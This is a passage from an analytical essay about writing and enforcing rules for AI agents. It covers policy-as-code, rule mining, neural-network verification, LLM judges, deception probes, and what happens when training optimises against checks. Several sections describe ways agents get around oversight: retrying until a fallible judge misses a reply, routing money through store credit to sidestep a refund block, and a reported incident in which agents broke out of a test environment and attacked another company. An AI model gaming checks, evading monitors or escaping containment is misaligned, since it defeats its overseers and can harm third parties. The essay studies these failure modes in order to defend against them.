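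The 74% figure depends on which policies were chosen, as the range from 60% to 94% suggests. It also includes requirements that nobody had yet turned into code. Ten of the 34 enforceable medical requirements needed expertise that the researchers didn't have, such as knowing the right dosage units for each drug. Hong and colleagues still consider the figure a lower bound, because other methods might enforce more. The figure also weights all requirements equally. Four of the refund agent's six rules would count as enforceable by the same standard, but the other two are about fairness and honesty, which are important to a shop.

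The checks are useful even for capable models. In tests with the full policy in the prompt, agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-5 broke enforceable requirements in 20% to 78% of runs, depending on the model and the tasks. The checks prevented all these violations by construction. Task success rose in every comparison, although some of the increases could be due to chance.

### Agents with open-ended tasks

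The 74% comes from agents with a fixed set of tools. Of the 80 benchmarks, 55 test general-purpose agents, which can browse the web or run arbitrary commands, and none of those 55 had verifiable rules for the agent as a whole. The share of their requirements that code could enforce is therefore unknown and may be much lower.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains why such rules are hard to write. A general-purpose agent combines tools as it works and can visit any web address, so nobody can list its possible actions in advance. Its permissions also have to change with each task. Typical requirements, such as not sharing sensitive data, use words whose meaning depends on context.

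Even for specialised agents, a developer can't always recover a policy from examples of correct behaviour. Hong and colleagues had planned to write policies for 20 other specialised benchmarks based on what each one rewarded, but the tasks often conflicted. One task in a benchmark for sales software required the agent to refuse, on privacy grounds, to assess whether a potential customer was "qualified" based on recent discussions. Another task required it to answer almost the same question, so no rule could satisfy both unless the benchmark was changed.

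### Rules written by a language model

Writing rules by hand takes time, so several groups have used language models to write them. Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1, now an old model, to write AgentSpec rules for a robot arm. The prompt contained a description of the agent and its tools, three sample rules, and 25 of the benchmark's 250 dangerous tasks. The researchers also summarised the data as ten safety guidelines for the model to implement.

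The paper reports a precision of 95.56% (the share of blocked tasks that were dangerous) and a recall of 70.96% (the share of dangerous tasks that the rules blocked). But it also gives 95.56% as the share of dangerous tasks blocked, which would make it the recall. The arithmetic fits this second account, because 215 of the 225 remaining tasks is 95.56% and 215 of 303 is 70.96%. The labels may therefore be swapped, in which case the rules blocked 215 dangerous tasks and 88 safe ones. The rules missed 29% of the dangerous tasks if the labels are right, but only 4% if they are swapped.

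Some of the model's rules were too narrow, and others were too broad. One rule meant to stop the robot from heating unsuitable objects didn't cover a kettle full of wine. Another, meant to prevent damage from spilled liquids, banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Rules for the coding agent blocked 87.26% of risky programs, but some protected only the files named in the examples. For the self-driving system, the model's rules prevented five of eight traffic violations, while the hand-written rules had prevented all eight. One of the model's rules imposed the speed limit for fog and rain only in the fast lane.

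### What each kind of mistake costs

Suppose a shop handles 10,000 refund requests a month, and 100 of them break rule 2. If the checks miss 29% of these, 29 forbidden refunds go through. If the checks also block 3% of the 9,900 permitted requests, they turn away 297 customers. At $60 per refund, the misses cost $1,740. If an employee can resolve each wrongly blocked request for $5, the false alarms cost $1,485. The costs are similar despite the very different error rates because permitted requests are far more common. In a hospital, a single missed allergy could do more harm than hundreds of delayed prescriptions.

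False alarms are easier to notice than missed violations. A customer who can't get her refund will complain, but one who gets money she isn't owed probably won't. A developer who corrects rules only in response to complaints will therefore make them more and more permissive. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) warns that too many false alarms can also lead to missed violations, because developers may switch off a check that blocks too much legitimate work.

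### Translating an 88-rule medical policy

Mondl and colleagues at the company Sondera built a system that translates a written policy into Cedar, Amazon's open-source language for access rules. Gemini 3 Pro writes the rules. A conventional program then checks them for syntax errors, contradictions and conditions that have no effect, and Gemini 2.5 Flash checks whether they match the written policy. If the rules fail either check, Gemini 3 Pro revises them.

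The researchers applied the system to the 88-rule medical policy, for which Hong and colleagues had written checks for 23 rules by hand. They claim that their translation covers substantially more of the policy, but they don't report how many of the 88 rules. Of the 39 Cedar rules in the appendix that block actions, only 19 have labels that trace them to the policy. The other 20 come from the earlier study's server code, which Claude Opus 4.7 helped to transcribe. One Cedar rule can cover several policy rules, so the claim may be true, but the published numbers don't establish it.

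The researchers replayed recorded runs and noted which ones the Cedar rules would have blocked. In 49 of them, a simulated user had tried to make the agent break the policy while the server's hand-written checks were on. The Cedar rules would have blocked 42 of these runs. In five of the remaining seven, the agent had made no tool call, and in the other two it had only read data.

When the agent tried to write to a medical record, Cedar blocked all 32 hostile runs but also 85 of the 86 runs with ordinary users. A rule against all writing would have done about the same in those runs.

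Some of the blocks were probably justified. The policy requires the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before each write, and the recorded agents may have skipped this step. A live agent might have read the error message, asked for confirmation and continued. But Mondl and colleagues didn't measure false alarms or completed tasks, so their test can't show whether the agent would still be useful under the rules.

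The Cedar rules also contain decisions that the policy's authors never made:

- *An invented number.* The instruction to retrieve only what the task needs became a limit of 50 records per query.
- *A lost exception.* The policy allows a duplicate entry if the user confirms that it is intentional. The Cedar rule forbids all duplicates, because the recordings contained no such confirmations.
- *Opposite defaults.* Two rules require confirmation before a write. If the data about confirmation is missing, one of them blocks the write and the other doesn't.
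- *Conflicting priorities.* One rule forbids marking an order as "stat", meaning urgent, unless the user asked for urgency. Another, copied from the server, forbids every other priority. A routine order can satisfy both only if the agent leaves the priority out.

A program that looks for contradictions wouldn't report the last pair, because an order that really is urgent satisfies both rules.

### Why a program can't confirm the translation

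*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a natural test of a translation, which is whether the prose and the formal policy allow the same actions in every state the system can reach. A solver can compare two formulas this way. Given the two readings of rule 2, it could produce a case where they differ, like Mia's new gift card. But to compare a formula with the manager's sentence, the solver would need the sentence translated into a formula too, and that translation is what the test is supposed to check. A language model can read the sentence directly, but its verdict may be wrong, just as the translation may be.

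Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, proves that a system design preserves its invariants whatever actions the agents propose, but points out that the system will also enforce an invariant that doesn't match the real policy. Sterling proposes that a human expert first write an ontology, a structured description of the things, processes and policy rules in a field. A language model then derives at least one invariant from each policy rule. The expert would have to define "gift card" before anyone writes a formula about it. Sterling reports that models derive the invariants well but gives no measurements.

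People can still find many mistakes with some help from software. In one method, a second model receives only the formula and describes it in English, and the manager compares the description with what she meant. She won't see the ambiguity if the description just repeats "an existing gift card", so it is more useful to ask the model what the formula allows. The answer "the agent may create a new gift card and refund the order to it" would alert a manager who wanted the stricter reading.

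The developer can also ask the manager to decide specific cases and compare her answers with the formula's results. Cases on which two translations disagree are the most informative, because each answer rules out at least one of them. But agreement on 100 cases doesn't guarantee agreement on the next one, and two translations may share a mistake. If the manager's own answers conflict, as the labels did in the sales benchmark, the policy needs revising.

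Finally, an expert can review the formal rules. This will probably catch the limit of 50 records, but a reviewer who reads only the formal rules won't notice what they omit. To measure coverage, the reviewer has to look for a formal rule for each sentence of the prose policy. The labels on Mondl and colleagues' Cedar rules make this easier because each label gives the policy section or line of server code behind the rule.

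### Learning rules from recorded behaviour

Specification mining infers rules from what a program does rather than from written text. The best-known tool is Daikon, which Michael Ernst and colleagues developed in the late 1990s. It records the values of variables while a program runs, typically at the start and end of each procedure. It then tests a long list of possible conditions, such as "x is never zero" or "x is at most y", discards those that the recorded values contradict, and keeps the rest as likely invariants.

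If Daikon analysed 500 refunds by the shop's agent, it might report the following:

| Reported condition | What the shop wants |
|---|---|
| refunded ≤ paid | This is rule 3 |
| method = order.payment_method | Too strict, because gift cards are also allowed |
| amount ≤ 450 | No such limit |

Daikon would report the second condition if no customer in the sample had chosen a gift card, and the third if no refund had exceeded $450. More data would remove both. But if the agent consistently made the mistake of refunding postage, in violation of the shop's policy, Daikon would report this as an invariant too, no matter how much data it had.

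Researchers have started to apply similar methods to agents. Mondl and colleagues mention 2026 work by Abaev and colleagues on learning access rules from agents' recorded runs. The older field of process mining also checks businesses' event logs against workflow models, and *AgentLTL* (2026) adapts this to agents' tool calls. Such a check is informative only if the workflow model prescribes the right procedure. If a developer derives the model from the agent's own log, the agent will seem to comply even where it is wrong.

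In most of the runs that Sharma and colleagues studied, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke the tau²-bench policy against combining text with a tool call. A tool that mines rules from those runs and tolerates a few exceptions might produce a rule requiring that combination in every run.

Mined rules are still useful as suggestions. A manager can accept or reject "refunded ≤ paid" much faster than she can think of it herself, and if a rule held for the old version of an agent but not for the new one, somebody should examine the change. Recorded runs can also reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to prohibit. According to *AgentLTL*, Cemri and colleagues identified 14 kinds in more than 1,600 runs of systems with several agents. But the researchers first had to decide what counted as a failure, which they couldn't learn from the recordings alone.

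## Why do some rules about learned behaviour have no usable specification?

Rule 6 forbids the agent to mislead the customer. A manager can recognise many breaches, but nobody has written a formula that picks out all misleading replies and no others. The rule resembles the quarter or so of requirements that Hong and colleagues thought ordinary code probably couldn't enforce. Such rules lack a usable specification for different reasons. Sometimes developers trained a model because nobody could write down the function it was meant to learn. Other rules refer to something that no log contains, become clear only as people judge cases, or have exceptions that nobody can list. The reason determines what a developer can do instead.

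### A collision-avoidance network and a car's camera

The ACAS Xu system advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. It originally used a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, and its developers trained 45 small neural networks that could replace the table and take up less than three megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked these networks against exact requirements. Each network has five numeric inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five advisories, such as "strong right" or "clear of conflict", and the system picks the one with the lowest score.

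Each input is a physical quantity, so an engineer can write requirements in terms of the inputs. For example, if the other aircraft is between 250 and 400 feet away and approaching from the left, within stated ranges of angle and speed, the network must output "strong right". The researchers' program, also named Reluplex, searches for an input that breaks the requirement. If it proves that none exists, the requirement holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in those ranges. Earlier tests had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which couldn't rule out an error between the tested points.

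The search is difficult because each network contains 300 units that output the larger of their input and zero, so a naive method would have to consider up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units. Reluplex avoids most of them, but proving one property on 41 of the networks still took more than four days of computing. Later tools can handle larger networks.

Six of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues tested held on every network they tried. One that failed required the network to repeat the previous advice or report no conflict when that advice was "weak left" and the two aircraft were far apart in height. Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither, and its output also contradicted the lookup table. This was easy to classify as a mistake because the table gave the exact function that the networks were imitating.

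The rule that a car must brake for every pedestrian has no usable specification, because nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of the three million numbers that make up a million-pixel camera image. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) makes the same point about stop signs. A formula would have to cover the position, shape and orientation of every possible sign at the level of pixels. If somebody could write that formula, a programmer could build the detector from it without machine learning.

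### Local robustness as a substitute

Engineers who can't specify the right label often verify that the label is stable. A network f is locally robust at an input x if every input within a distance ε of x receives the same label as x:

∀x′ [ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε → f(x′) = f(x) ]

The distance ‖x − x′‖ could be the largest change in any single pixel. The formula doesn't mention pedestrians, so it works for any network that assigns labels. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) reports that research on verifying machine learning has concentrated on local robustness because it is often impractical or even impossible to specify what a network should do with images or text.

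On one ACAS Xu network, Katz and colleagues tested local robustness at five arbitrary points. For one of these points, they found an input within 0.05 of it that changed the advisory, and proved that no input within 0.025 did.

Such a proof doesn't establish that the label is right. A network that labels every image "clear road" is robust for every ε. If a network labels a picture of a pedestrian "shadow", a proof of local robustness at that picture guarantees the same mistake on every picture nearby. The proof also covers little of what happens on a road. If the pedestrian takes one step left, many pixels change a great deal, and the new image falls outside the neighbourhood the proof covers. Making ε larger doesn't necessarily help, because a large neighbourhood may include images with different correct labels, and a robust network must then mislabel some of them.

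Small changes can matter even more in text. "The parcel did arrive" and "the parcel did not arrive" differ by one word, but the agent should treat them differently. Rule 5 avoids this problem by comparing requests that state the same facts, rather than requests with similar wording.

Xie and colleagues propose using a second network as part of the specification. They train a network g to recognise stop signs and then try to prove that whenever g(x) = "yes", the car's network f outputs "decelerate". Existing tools can check this because it is an exact statement about two networks. But if g fails to recognise a sign, the formula requires nothing of f. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f, and preferably giving it a different design, so the two networks are less likely to make the same mistakes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes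 a generalisation of this method and acknowledges that the guarantee is only as good as the network in the specification.

### Facts that no log contains

Suppose the shop adds a rule against refunding customers who lie about missing parcels. Two customers with the same purchase history send the same message saying a parcel never came, but only one is telling the truth. Since the two logs are identical, any program that reads only the log must give both customers the same verdict and will be wrong about one of them. A more capable model doesn't solve this, because its input doesn't show whether the parcel arrived.

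The shop can sometimes record the missing fact, for example by asking couriers to photograph each delivery. It can also replace the rule with one about observable behaviour, such as requiring an employee to review a customer's third claim in a year. That rule is easy to check, but it will also affect honest customers with an unreliable courier.

An agent's intent raises the same difficulty. The agent might tell Mia Garcia that a gift card is "the quickest way to get your money back" because card refunds really are slow, or because training rewarded it for keeping money in the shop. If rule 6 prohibits only deliberate deception, the text can't show whether the agent broke it, because the sentence is the same in both cases. If the rule prohibits any reply that leaves the customer with a false belief, compliance depends on what Mia believes instead of the agent's intent, and the log doesn't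 contain that either. The shop could collect some evidence about customers' beliefs by asking a sample of them what they expect to happen next.

### Criteria that change as people see cases

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) coined the term "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* They built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write checks on a language model's output, and tested it with nine practitioners. The sample task was to extract the names of entities, such as companies, from 100 tweets. Participants edited criteria suggested by a model, then graded outputs as good or bad. EvalGen chose the checks that best matched their grades.

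The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but discovered those criteria while grading. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For instance, two participants first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after reading more outputs they wanted to require only that most of them were.

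Participants could also mean different things by the same words. All of them had a criterion against hashtags, but one didn't want "Nike" extracted at all if the tweet contained it only as "#Nike", while another wanted "Nike" extracted without the symbol. Both received the same code, which searched for the symbol and matched only the second participant's grades.

The study was small, and most participants worked on a task the researchers had chosen, so their views may have been less settled than they would be about their own products. But even engineers with exact numbers sometimes revise a requirement after seeing a violation. One ACAS Xu property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 of the 36 networks the property applied to, but the behaviour was later judged acceptable because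 the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice.

Such revisions are a problem because a specification should be independent of the system it is used to judge. The participants who changed "all" to "most" may have realised what they had wanted from the start, or they may have lowered their standard to fit what the model could do. We can't tell which from their grades. A developer can at least keep a record of the change. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) did this with dietitians, mathematics teachers and lay users, who wrote their criteria before seeing any outputs and revised them afterward.

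Later studies suggest that experience doesn't always bring people closer to the right standard. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts compared a chatbot's answers with a model's scores. When they disagreed with the scores, they tried to clarify the criteria's wording and added guidance, which probably improved the criteria. But *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes evaluators who became more familiar with their criteria over two rounds without necessarily judging more accurately. In one case, they gave more weight to an answer's length and apparent effort than to its factual accuracy.

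Some of what looks like drift may be ordinary inconsistency. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The reliability of the overall rating was 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. One person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points out of 10 to be confidently distinguished from noise. The average rose by 0.44 points, which could be due to chance, and the relative importance of qualities such as originality and clarity stayed about the same. Despite the paper's title, these results are better evidence that individual ratings are noisy than that standards shifted in one direction.

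For rule 6, the manager could label a set of replies as misleading or not, relabel some of them a month later, and see how often her two labels agree. If they agree only 85% of the time, we can't expect any check to match her labels much more often than that.

### Exceptions that nobody can list

Rule 2 needed an exception for customers who have closed their credit cards. That exception is manageable because a card has only a few possible statuses, and the developer can decide what to do about each. Other rules have exceptions that depend on almost anything about the situation.

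Suppose the agent must answer truthfully when an authenticated customer asks what is in an order. A husband orders a necklace for his wife's birthday from their shared account, and she asks what the parcel contains. Most people would want the agent to preserve the surprise, so the developer adds an exception for gifts. But if she asks because she doesn't recognise the payment and is about to report it as fraud, the agent should probably tell her something. Each exception is easy to write once somebody has thought of it, but no one can show that the list is complete.

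Lawmakers face the same choice between precise rules and open standards. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) explains that legislators may leave a law open on purpose so that it can adapt to circumstances they didn't foresee. This works tolerably well because agencies can clarify the law, courts follow earlier decisions, and people can appeal. The written principles that developers use to train and guide models have few such safeguards.

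He and colleagues illustrate the risk by having GPT-4, now an old model, play an elevator operator bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. A couple wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus. GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them inside for their safety. After the researchers told it that some time had passed, it let the couple out because continued confinement might do more harm than good. The laws don't specify how to weigh confinement against infection, so the model's interpretation determined what happened to the couple.

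The researchers then tested two methods borrowed from law. One revises an ambiguous rule to reduce disagreement about how it applies, and the other adds instructions on how to interpret it. On 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots, both methods made a panel of interpreters' verdicts significantly more consistent. Consistency lets customers predict how the shop will treat them. But a panel can agree on a bad interpretation, so it makes sense for the shop to send unfamiliar cases to an employee and keep her decisions as precedents.

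### How far necessary conditions go for rule 6

Rule 6 has all of these difficulties. Nobody can write a function from text to "misleading", the customer's beliefs are unobserved, the manager refines her idea of the rule as she reads replies, and leaving out a fact can be harmless in one conversation and serious in the next. But the developer can still write down conditions that an acceptable reply should meet:

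- State no delivery date absent from the order record.
- State no refund amount that differs from the refund tool's output.
- Announce a refund only if the tool reported success.
- Attribute nothing to the shop's policy that the written policy doesn't contain.

The first three conditions are easy to check if the runtime, rather than the model, inserts dates, amounts and refund notices into the message. If the model writes them as free text, the program also has to recognise phrases such as "by the weekend" as delivery dates. The conditions would prevent some common violations, such as the false statements about refunds that Cao and colleagues found.

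A reply can meet every condition and still mislead. Suppose the record for Mia's replacement jacket gives a delivery date of June 12, but also notes that the warehouse has run out of the jacket and expects more on June 20. Mia asks whether she will have it for a trip on June 14, and the agent writes, "Your order shows a delivery date of June 12, two days before your trip." The date is in the record and the sentence is true, but Mia will expect the jacket in time and probably won't buy another.

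The developer could respond by requiring the agent to mention any note about stock. The agent might then add, "There is a stock note on the order, as there often is in summer." If this is true, the reply meets the new condition too, but Mia will still think the jacket is coming. Requiring the agent to quote the note in full doesn't solve the problem either, because the quotation could follow six paragraphs about the returns policy.

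The conditions are not sufficient for a good reply. They are not strictly necessary either, since a courier may have given the agent a correct new date that isn't in the record yet. The developer could instead look for sufficient conditions, for example by allowing only a few approved messages. "An employee will reply to your question tomorrow" is unlikely to mislead anyone if an employee does reply. But an agent that could send only such messages would be of little use, since most useful replies meet the necessary conditions without meeting the sufficient ones.

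### Ordinary software has partial specifications too

A software engineer could reasonably object that none of this is peculiar to AI. Nobody has a complete specification of a web browser, and the bank's condition b ≥ 0 permits a bank that refuses every withdrawal. Shankar and colleagues note that developers of ordinary software face a similar problem when they choose tests that will give them confidence in their code. Engineers use partial specifications anyway, because each one excludes some bad behaviour. The ten ACAS Xu properties covered only certain kinds of encounter, and checking one of them still revealed a defect.

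This objection is right that partial checks are useful. The shop should use the four conditions, just as it should enforce rule 3, although neither makes the agent a good one. But the objection gives weaker support for treating rule 6 like other requirements, for two reasons.

An engineer can often complete a partial specification when it matters. For example, "the output is in ascending order" only partially specifies sorting, because a program could satisfy it by always returning an empty list. The engineer can complete the specification by adding "the output contains the same items as the input". But nobody knows what to add to the four conditions to complete rule 6.

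The other reason is that nobody can read a language model to judge the behaviour the specification leaves open. In an ordinary program, a colleague can read the code for that part and decide whether it serves its purpose. A shop that has checked the four conditions can therefore tell customers that its agent doesn't invent delivery dates, but it has much less reason to say that the agent doesn't mislead them.

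### A language model as the judge

Many developers use a second language model as a judge to decide predicates that code can't. The judge receives the rule, the conversation and the proposed reply, and labels the reply as misleading or not. As with the Airlock's appointed expert, a monitor can then enforce only that the judge approved each reply. The judge has the same role as the specification network of Xie and colleagues, but it works on text instead of images and usually without a proof.

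Suppose the agent sends 10,000 replies, of which 100 are misleading. The judge has a recall of 95%, so it flags 95 of the 100. It also has a false-positive rate of 5%, so it flags 495 of the 9,900 acceptable replies. This makes 590 alarms, of which only 95, or 16%, are real. The false alarms dominate because acceptable replies are so much more common. The same judge produces very different results if the agent is better or worse:

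| Misleading replies per 10,000 | Alarms | Real alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,400 | 950 | 68% |
| 100 | 590 | 95 | 16% |
| 10 | 509 | about 10 | 2% |

For half of the alarms to be real in the middle row, the false-positive rate would have to fall below 1%.

Whether 16% is good enough depends on what the shop does with an alarm. If an employee spends two minutes reviewing each of the 590 alarms, the work takes about 20 hours and finds 95 misleading replies. A random sample of 590 replies would contain about six, so reviewing the replies the judge flags finds about 16 times as many. If the monitor automatically blocks every flagged reply, it stops about five acceptable replies for every misleading one.

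If two judges made independent errors, requiring them to agree would reduce the false alarms to about 25 and still catch 90 of the 100 misleading replies. But judges trained on similar text may flag the same harmless phrases, so the reduction in false alarms is probably smaller.

### How reliable are the judges?

The 95% and 5% in this example are assumptions. Many studies measure a judge's consistency, which is easier to determine than its accuracy. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two judges gave the same answer exactly the same score on reassessment in 97.3% and 92.3% of cases. A judge that approved every reply would reach 100%, so these figures don't show that the verdicts were correct. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that highly repeatable judges often have a severe position bias, meaning that their verdicts depend on where an answer appears in the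 prompt. Judges' rankings also changed by up to 14 places between benchmarks, so a shop can't assume that a judge with a good published score will do well on its own conversations.

Model judges agree with each other less than they agree with their own repeated verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports 86% self-agreement when the model's output varies randomly, but only 76% agreement between judges. The self-agreement figure is comparable to agreement among people in some earlier studies. Taking the majority verdict from several runs of one judge removes much of the random variation, but not any systematic bias.

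The wording of the criteria can affect a judge's scores more than the judge's own randomness does. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), a model wrote three separate lists of criteria for each of 100 programming tasks, and a judge used them to score four solutions per task. Scores varied about four times as much between lists as between repeated scorings with the same list. In one comparison of two lists, the four solutions ranked in the same order for only 33 of the 100 tasks. If the shop asks a model to write down what "misleading" means, a second attempt will probably lead to noticeably different verdicts.

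Other evidence suggests that judges may pay too little attention to the criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used 1,000 health conversations and reversed the criterion while leaving the conversation and the reply unchanged. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of cases for replies by one model and 32.2% for replies by another. The test itself may explain some of the unchanged verdicts. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and although the researchers checked them by hand, a reply can sometimes fail both versions. For example, a reply that recommends neither rest nor exercise fails both a criterion that requires recommending rest and one that requires recommending exercise. Even so, if a judge often gives the same verdict on a criterion and its opposite, it is probably responding to something else, such as the general quality of the reply.

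In some fields, researchers can compare judges' scores with exact results. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) had four judges score 792 agent runs whose final answers a program could mark as right or wrong. The judges agreed fairly closely, with scores for the same run typically differing by about five points, but their average score was only modestly associated with whether the answer was right. The researchers use the scores to diagnose partial progress, not to replace checking the answer.

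Judges can do well on more specific questions, as Cao and colleagues' judge did. But the researchers reviewed only the runs that the judge had flagged, so their review gives little evidence about the violations it missed. In the example with 10,000 replies, the judge leaves 9,410 unflagged, and five of them are misleading. To show that the violation rate among unflagged replies is below 0.1%, the shop would have to label about 3,000 of them and find no violations, by the 3/n bound. People would also have to do the labelling, and their criteria may change as they work.

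A cheaper test, which needs no labels, is to check whether a judge's verdict stays the same after translation or paraphrase. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) uses this test as part of its examination of six judges on about 350 prompts in six languages. A shop could run the test on its own replies, but like other metamorphic tests, it would miss a judge that is consistently wrong.

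### Reading predicates from a model's activations

A developer who has the model's weights can also look for evidence of deception in its activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight of its own and adds the results, and a high total counts as a sign of deception. Researchers choose the probe's weights using examples they have labelled honest or deceptive. In the simplest version that *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes, the weights are the difference between the average activations of the two groups.

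Probe scores can also vary with the topic or setting of a conversation. To correct for this, *Telling FIBS* (2026) adds the question "Did you respond truthfully?" after the reply and runs the probe twice, once with the answer "Yes" filled in and once with "No". Subtracting one score from the other removes whatever the conversation adds to both. The paper concludes that probes can detect sabotage and can catch deception that a model doesn't express in words.

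Probes may fail on examples unlike those in their training data. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested linear probes on Google's Gemma 3 models and found them fragile after standard training. Probes trained on more writing styles reached an average AUROC of about 0.98 on styles they hadn't encountered. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive reply scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

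This is a good result, but false alarms remain a problem. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, an AUROC of 0.98 means a recall of about 90% at a false-positive rate of 5%. With 100 deceptive replies in 10,000, the probe would raise about 585 alarms, of which 90 would be real. That is slightly worse than the judge in the earlier example.

These results show that activations can contain information that separates the replies researchers labelled deceptive from those they labelled honest, but not that a probe measures intent. One hypothesis Kumar examines is that the probes respond to computational entropy, roughly uncertainty, which might accompany deception without being the same thing. A probe also depends on labelled examples, so a probe for a vague predicate has the same problem as a judge.

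Even a perfect deception probe wouldn't determine whether an agent had followed rule 6. The agent that gave Mia the date of June 12 may never have retrieved the note about stock. If so, the probe would find no deception, but Mia would still leave for her trip without a jacket.

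## Does a checked rule still hold when the agent is optimised against the check?

A shop with a judge or probe that flags misleading replies can record each verdict for people to read later, block the action, or use the verdict as a reward or penalty to train the agent to get fewer flags. Only training changes the model's weights. It makes behaviour that gets good verdicts more likely, whether or not the shop wanted that behaviour.

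### Why a penalty doesn't make an invariant

In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks, scores each attempt, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Suppose the refund agent's score depends on customers' ratings, and sending a refund to an account that isn't on record, in violation of rule 2, raises the score by 1. The shop subtracts 5 whenever it detects such a refund, but it detects only one in ten. On average, a violation then changes the score by

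1 − 0.1 × 5 = +0.5

so training makes violations more common. Breaking the rule pays whenever the gain is larger than the penalty times the probability of detection. To make it unprofitable here, the shop would need a penalty above 10 or a detection rate above 20%.

With a penalty of 20, the agent loses 1 per violation on average (1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1), but it may still gain from some violations, because the 10% may be an average over different kinds. If half of them have an 18% chance of detection and the other half 2%, the agent loses 2.6 on average from the first kind and gains 0.6 from the second. Training will reduce the first kind and increase the second. If all violations end up being of the second kind and the total stays at 100 a month, the number the shop detects will fall by 80%, from ten to two.

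Large penalties also make false alarms more harmful. If the check wrongly flags 5% of proper refunds, a penalty of 20 cancels, on average, the gain of 1 from each proper refund, so the agent does just as well by refusing everyone.

A penalty only lowers the probability of violations, even if it always outweighs what the agent gains from them. An invariant has to hold in every run, including runs unlike any in training. A check in the refund tool's code makes rule 3 hold in every run because it rejects any excessive refund, regardless of how much the agent would gain from it.

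A block by a fallible judge is weaker, because an agent that can retry may get past the judge without any training. If the judge misses 5% of misleading replies, and its errors on different versions are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 misleading versions will get through. A shop that uses such a judge should therefore limit the number of attempts.

### What a block leaves uncovered

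Suppose the refund tool reliably enforces rule 2, and the agent also has a tool for giving store credit as an apology for late deliveries. A customer who paid $80 by credit card asks the agent to send the money to a friend. The refund tool rejects the call. The agent then issues $80 of store credit to the friend's account, and the customer gives the agent five stars. The formula for rule 2 is still true, because it covers only refunds. Rule 3 doesn't count the credit either, so the customer could get another $80 back on her card.

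The agent doesn't have to plan this. If a few attempts in training happened to include the store credit and received high ratings, training would make that sequence of calls more likely.

The shop can restate the rule in terms of effects, so that refunds, credits and discounts on an order together never exceed the amount paid and go only to permitted accounts. Somebody then has to decide for every new tool whether it moves value to a customer. The safe default is to withhold a tool from the agent until somebody has made that decision. (As with any monitor, every relevant action must also pass through the check.)

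A much more serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents were running with reduced safeguards and that pursuit of a higher score contributed to the incident. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that developers shouldn't rely on isolation alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models search for gaps in the barriers.

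### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government uses them for control. The usual short version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

This can happen with the four conditions for rule 6, such as stating only delivery dates that are in the order record. Suppose there are 1,000 replies the agent might plausibly give to a question about delivery. Of these, 900 meet all four conditions, and 18 of those 900 are misleading. Before training, a reply that meets the conditions is honest 98% of the time. But customers may rate the 18 misleading replies highest, because those replies promise what customers want to hear. If the shop trains the agent for high ratings and rejects any reply that breaks a condition, the agent will choose from the 18 more and more often. Its replies will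 still meet the conditions, but that will no longer be strong evidence that they are honest.

Under optimisation, an enforced predicate therefore still holds, but the intention behind it may not be met. This does little harm for rule 3, because "refunds never total more than was paid" is very nearly what the shop wants. The more a predicate differs from the intention, the more ways an optimised agent has to satisfy the predicate without doing what was intended. Phan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues, which found across four domains that stronger optimisation can raise the measured reward while performance on the intended goal gets worse.

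### Training under a constraint

Researchers have developed several ways to train an agent under a constraint. Most start from a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. The agent learns a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost. As *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) defines it, the policy must keep the expected total cost at or below a threshold d:

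E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] ≤ d

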